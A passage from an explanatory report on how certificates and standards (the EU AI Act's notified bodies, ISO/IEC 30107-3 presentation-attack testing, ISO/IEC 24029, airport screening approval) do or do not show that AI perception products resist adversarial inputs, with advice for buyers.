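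Between updates, the scheme expects the vendor to monitor the product. Correct answers are often unavailable in daily use, so Schweighofer and colleagues recommend watching for changes in the inputs. They give a bound for this. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new mix of inputs (0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap), then

|old average error − new average error| ≤ d.

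This works better for gradual changes than for attacks, as do the fallback thresholds in the joint OT guidance. If attackers supply 1% of the inputs and the rest stay the same, d is at most 0.01, and the average error can rise by no more than one percentage point. Every attack may still be succeeding, and a monitor set to ignore such small shifts would never raise an alarm.

### Newer commercial certificates

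Other assessment companies are entering the market. TÜV SÜD, for example, offers manufacturers an early check of their products against the AI Act. According to PresseBox, the TÜV SÜD certificate doesn't replace the legally required declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for meeting EU law, and doesn't entitle anyone to use the CE mark. A buyer can treat the certificate as a sign of how far the vendor has got in preparing for the Act.

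In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). In an earlier announcement, BSI (2026) said it also tests algorithms and data sets to confirm that a system works as intended in real conditions. Before paying extra for a product with such a mark, a buyer should find out whether "as intended" covers attacks or only ordinary inputs.

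### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The AI Act requires that a notified body assess some high-risk systems. A notified body is an assessment body that a national authority has verified and reported to the European Commission and the other member states. Only these bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who must use one.

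| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Camera that searches a crowd for wanted people | The provider, if it has fully applied EU-recognised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety component for a water, gas or electricity network | The provider |
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | Whoever the law on that product requires |

Under the AI Act, providers of infrastructure systems must assess themselves by checking their own quality management and technical documentation. The July 2026 regulation lists the types of system for which authorities can designate notified bodies, and the list includes regulated products and three biometric uses but not infrastructure. If a vendor advertises an "AI Act certificate" for a water-network detector, it is therefore probably a voluntary commercial certificate, unless the detector also belongs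 to a regulated product.

The Act's preamble explains the difference partly by noting that existing certifiers have experience in product safety. Lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment at first, except for biometrics. The result is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm, because a camera that searches crowds may get an outside check while an AI component that helps keep a city's water safe doesn't. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to infrastructure, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

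Until the EU recognises standards for the Act's requirements, biometric providers must use a notified body. Once it recognises them, perhaps including the cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, a provider that applies them in full can assess itself. Publishing the delayed standards could therefore reduce the number of outside checks. The provider may still choose a notified body, and a buyer can make that choice a condition of purchase. VDE, a German technical association, points to another draft standard, prEN 18285, that would give assessors a common framework.

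A notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, the Act allows it to demand more evidence or run tests itself. These tests may include attacks on the system, but they don't have to, and the system still only needs to meet the "appropriate" level in Article 15.

Certificates from notified bodies last up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III and up to five for regulated products, and the notified body can extend them. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after its release, certain changes that its provider described in advance don't count as substantial. For example, a provider might document a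 monthly retraining that keeps accuracy above 95%. Each retraining could make the system vulnerable to new disguises even if accuracy stays at 96%, so the document should also set a minimum for robustness.

Jacobs and colleagues found that several product laws let manufacturers choose procedures that don't include regular audits of their quality management. Those audits are the main way an assessor can see how a vendor handles attacks discovered after the sale. The July 2026 regulation, still a proposal when they wrote, added a quality management assessment for high-risk AI in products covered by these laws, according to its text in the Official Journal of the European Union. Products that need no outside assessment under their own law don't need one merely because they contain AI.

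### Accreditation is not designation

Two companies have announced that they can assess biometric systems under the Act. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it, and said it was the first. Two weeks later, BSI reported a temporary accreditation from the same council. Both companies named the same three uses: identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions, and categorising people by physical or behavioural traits.

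Neither announcement mentions a designation as a notified body. Accreditation demonstrates competence and is a normal step towards designation, but a national authority still has to notify the company to the Commission. Until then, the company can't issue the certificate that the Act requires. A buyer should check NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, to see whether the company is listed and which types of system it may assess.

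An airport that buys passport gates gains little from these accreditations, because the gates generally aren't high-risk systems and their providers therefore don't need a notified body. A laboratory test against masks is more informative.

### Testing face recognition with masks and photographs

A presentation attack is an attempt to deceive a biometric system by showing its sensor something such as a printed photo, a video on a phone or a silicone mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how laboratories test products against these attacks and report the results. It is the closest existing model for certifying resistance to deception, because testers build the fakes and present them to the working product.

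The standard separates two kinds of error in the component that detects fakes:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as fakes.

Both figures are necessary, since a detector that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%. Another measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, covers system-level success, meaning how often the complete system accepts an attacker as another person. This differs from the model-level success that APCER measures, because a mask may get past the fake detector without resembling the victim closely enough to match the stored picture.

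Laboratories calculate APCER separately for each type of fake and use the worst result. Suppose a tester makes 150 attempts with each of six types. Five types never succeed, and the sixth, a latex mask, succeeds 45 times. The success rate over all 900 attempts is 5%, but the APCER is 30%, which is the success rate an attacker who knows about latex masks can expect. Tests of perimeter cameras and baggage software rarely report the worst type of attack so prominently.

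Under the standard, laboratories also consider how much time, skill, equipment and knowledge an attack takes, and commercial laboratories use these factors to define test levels. The American laboratory iBeta, for instance, uses cheap, simple fakes such as photographs at Level 1 and more elaborate masks at Level 2. A buyer who expects organised document fraud would learn little from a Level 1 result.

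ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark. The laboratory, the customer or a certification programme, such as that of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, sets one. A "conformity" letter may therefore mean only that the laboratory tested and reported in the prescribed way, so the error rates matter more than the letter. If none of 150 attempts with one type of mask succeeded, the true success rate for that type could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

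The standard sets no expiry date either. A report covers the version the laboratory tested, and a vendor that updates its software for detecting fakes needs new tests to support the old figures. New materials and cheaper printers can also make a result obsolete even if the product has not changed.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks, in which an attacker sends a deepfake directly into the data stream of an online face check as if it came from the camera. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers these attacks. Testers using ISO/IEC 30107-3 may also leave out eyeglasses specially computed to fool face recognition if their list contains only photos and masks.

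The method would transfer fairly easily to perimeter cameras. At the first level, testers could try to evade detection by using boxes and blankets or by crawling. At the second, they could have a copy of the product and several weeks to design printed patterns. The laboratory would report the most effective disguise at each level and the false alarm rate. Agreeing on which disguises to test would take work, but laboratories already sell such tests for face recognition without a universal pass mark.

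### Approval of airport screening equipment

Governments approve airport screening equipment, which limits what airports can choose. In Europe, manufacturers submit equipment to the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), in which national test centres use common methods. The European Commission can then grant an "EU Stamp", which allows airports across the EU to use the equipment. In the United States, the Transportation Security Laboratory, part of the Department of Homeland Security, tests whether equipment detects explosives. The Transportation Security Administration also tests how the equipment works at a checkpoint before buying it.

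US law requires certified equipment to detect, under realistic conditions, the amounts, configurations and types of explosive likely to destroy an aircraft. Because a bomber chooses how to arrange the material, the requirement to detect different configurations comes closer to modelling an attacker than an accuracy test on ordinary luggage does. But a new arrangement of explosives is different from an object designed to confuse a learning algorithm, like the metal pieces in *X-Adv*.

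The detailed detection standards and the test bags are secret on both sides of the Atlantic. This keeps smugglers from learning what the machines miss, but it also means the public can't tell from an approval whether testers used adversarial objects. An airport with suitable clearance can ask its national authority.

Approval may also cover only part of a machine. Governments have long tested explosives detection, but software that recognises guns and knives is newer. An airport that adds such software to an approved scanner needs to know whether the authority tested the new function and which software version it approved.

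### ISO/IEC 24029 is a method, not a certificate

Vendors sometimes cite ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. The first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, and the second explains how to use formal methods, such as the mathematical proofs described earlier. Neither part sets a level of robustness that a product must reach, so an assessment body cannot certify a product against them.

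A network described as "assessed according to ISO/IEC 24029" could have a proof that covers a controller's entire input range, or one that covers only changes of 1/255 to a few images. It may also have done badly in the assessment, because the method works equally well on weak networks. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is still useful in a contract as a shared vocabulary if the buyer specifies the range of inputs, the method and the required result.

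### What each scheme proves about adversarial inputs

| Scheme | What it proves about adversarial inputs | How long it lasts | Effect of a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing about a particular product | Three years, with yearly audits | None |
| TÜV Austria's Trusted AI | Someone assessed the model with suitable attacks; the required result varies by product | Three years, with yearly audits | Generally lost without a new assessment |
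| AI Act, self-assessment | The provider declares that its measures are appropriate | No fixed term | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| AI Act, notified body | An outsider accepted the provider's evidence and may have run its own tests | Up to four or five years, renewable | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 test report | Measured error rates for the fakes the laboratory used | No fixed term | Figures apply only to the tested version |
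| Airport equipment approval | Detection of secret test items; use of adversarial objects not public | Set by the authority | Depends on the authority's rules for new versions |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Nothing without the method, range and result | Not a certificate | Repeat the assessment |
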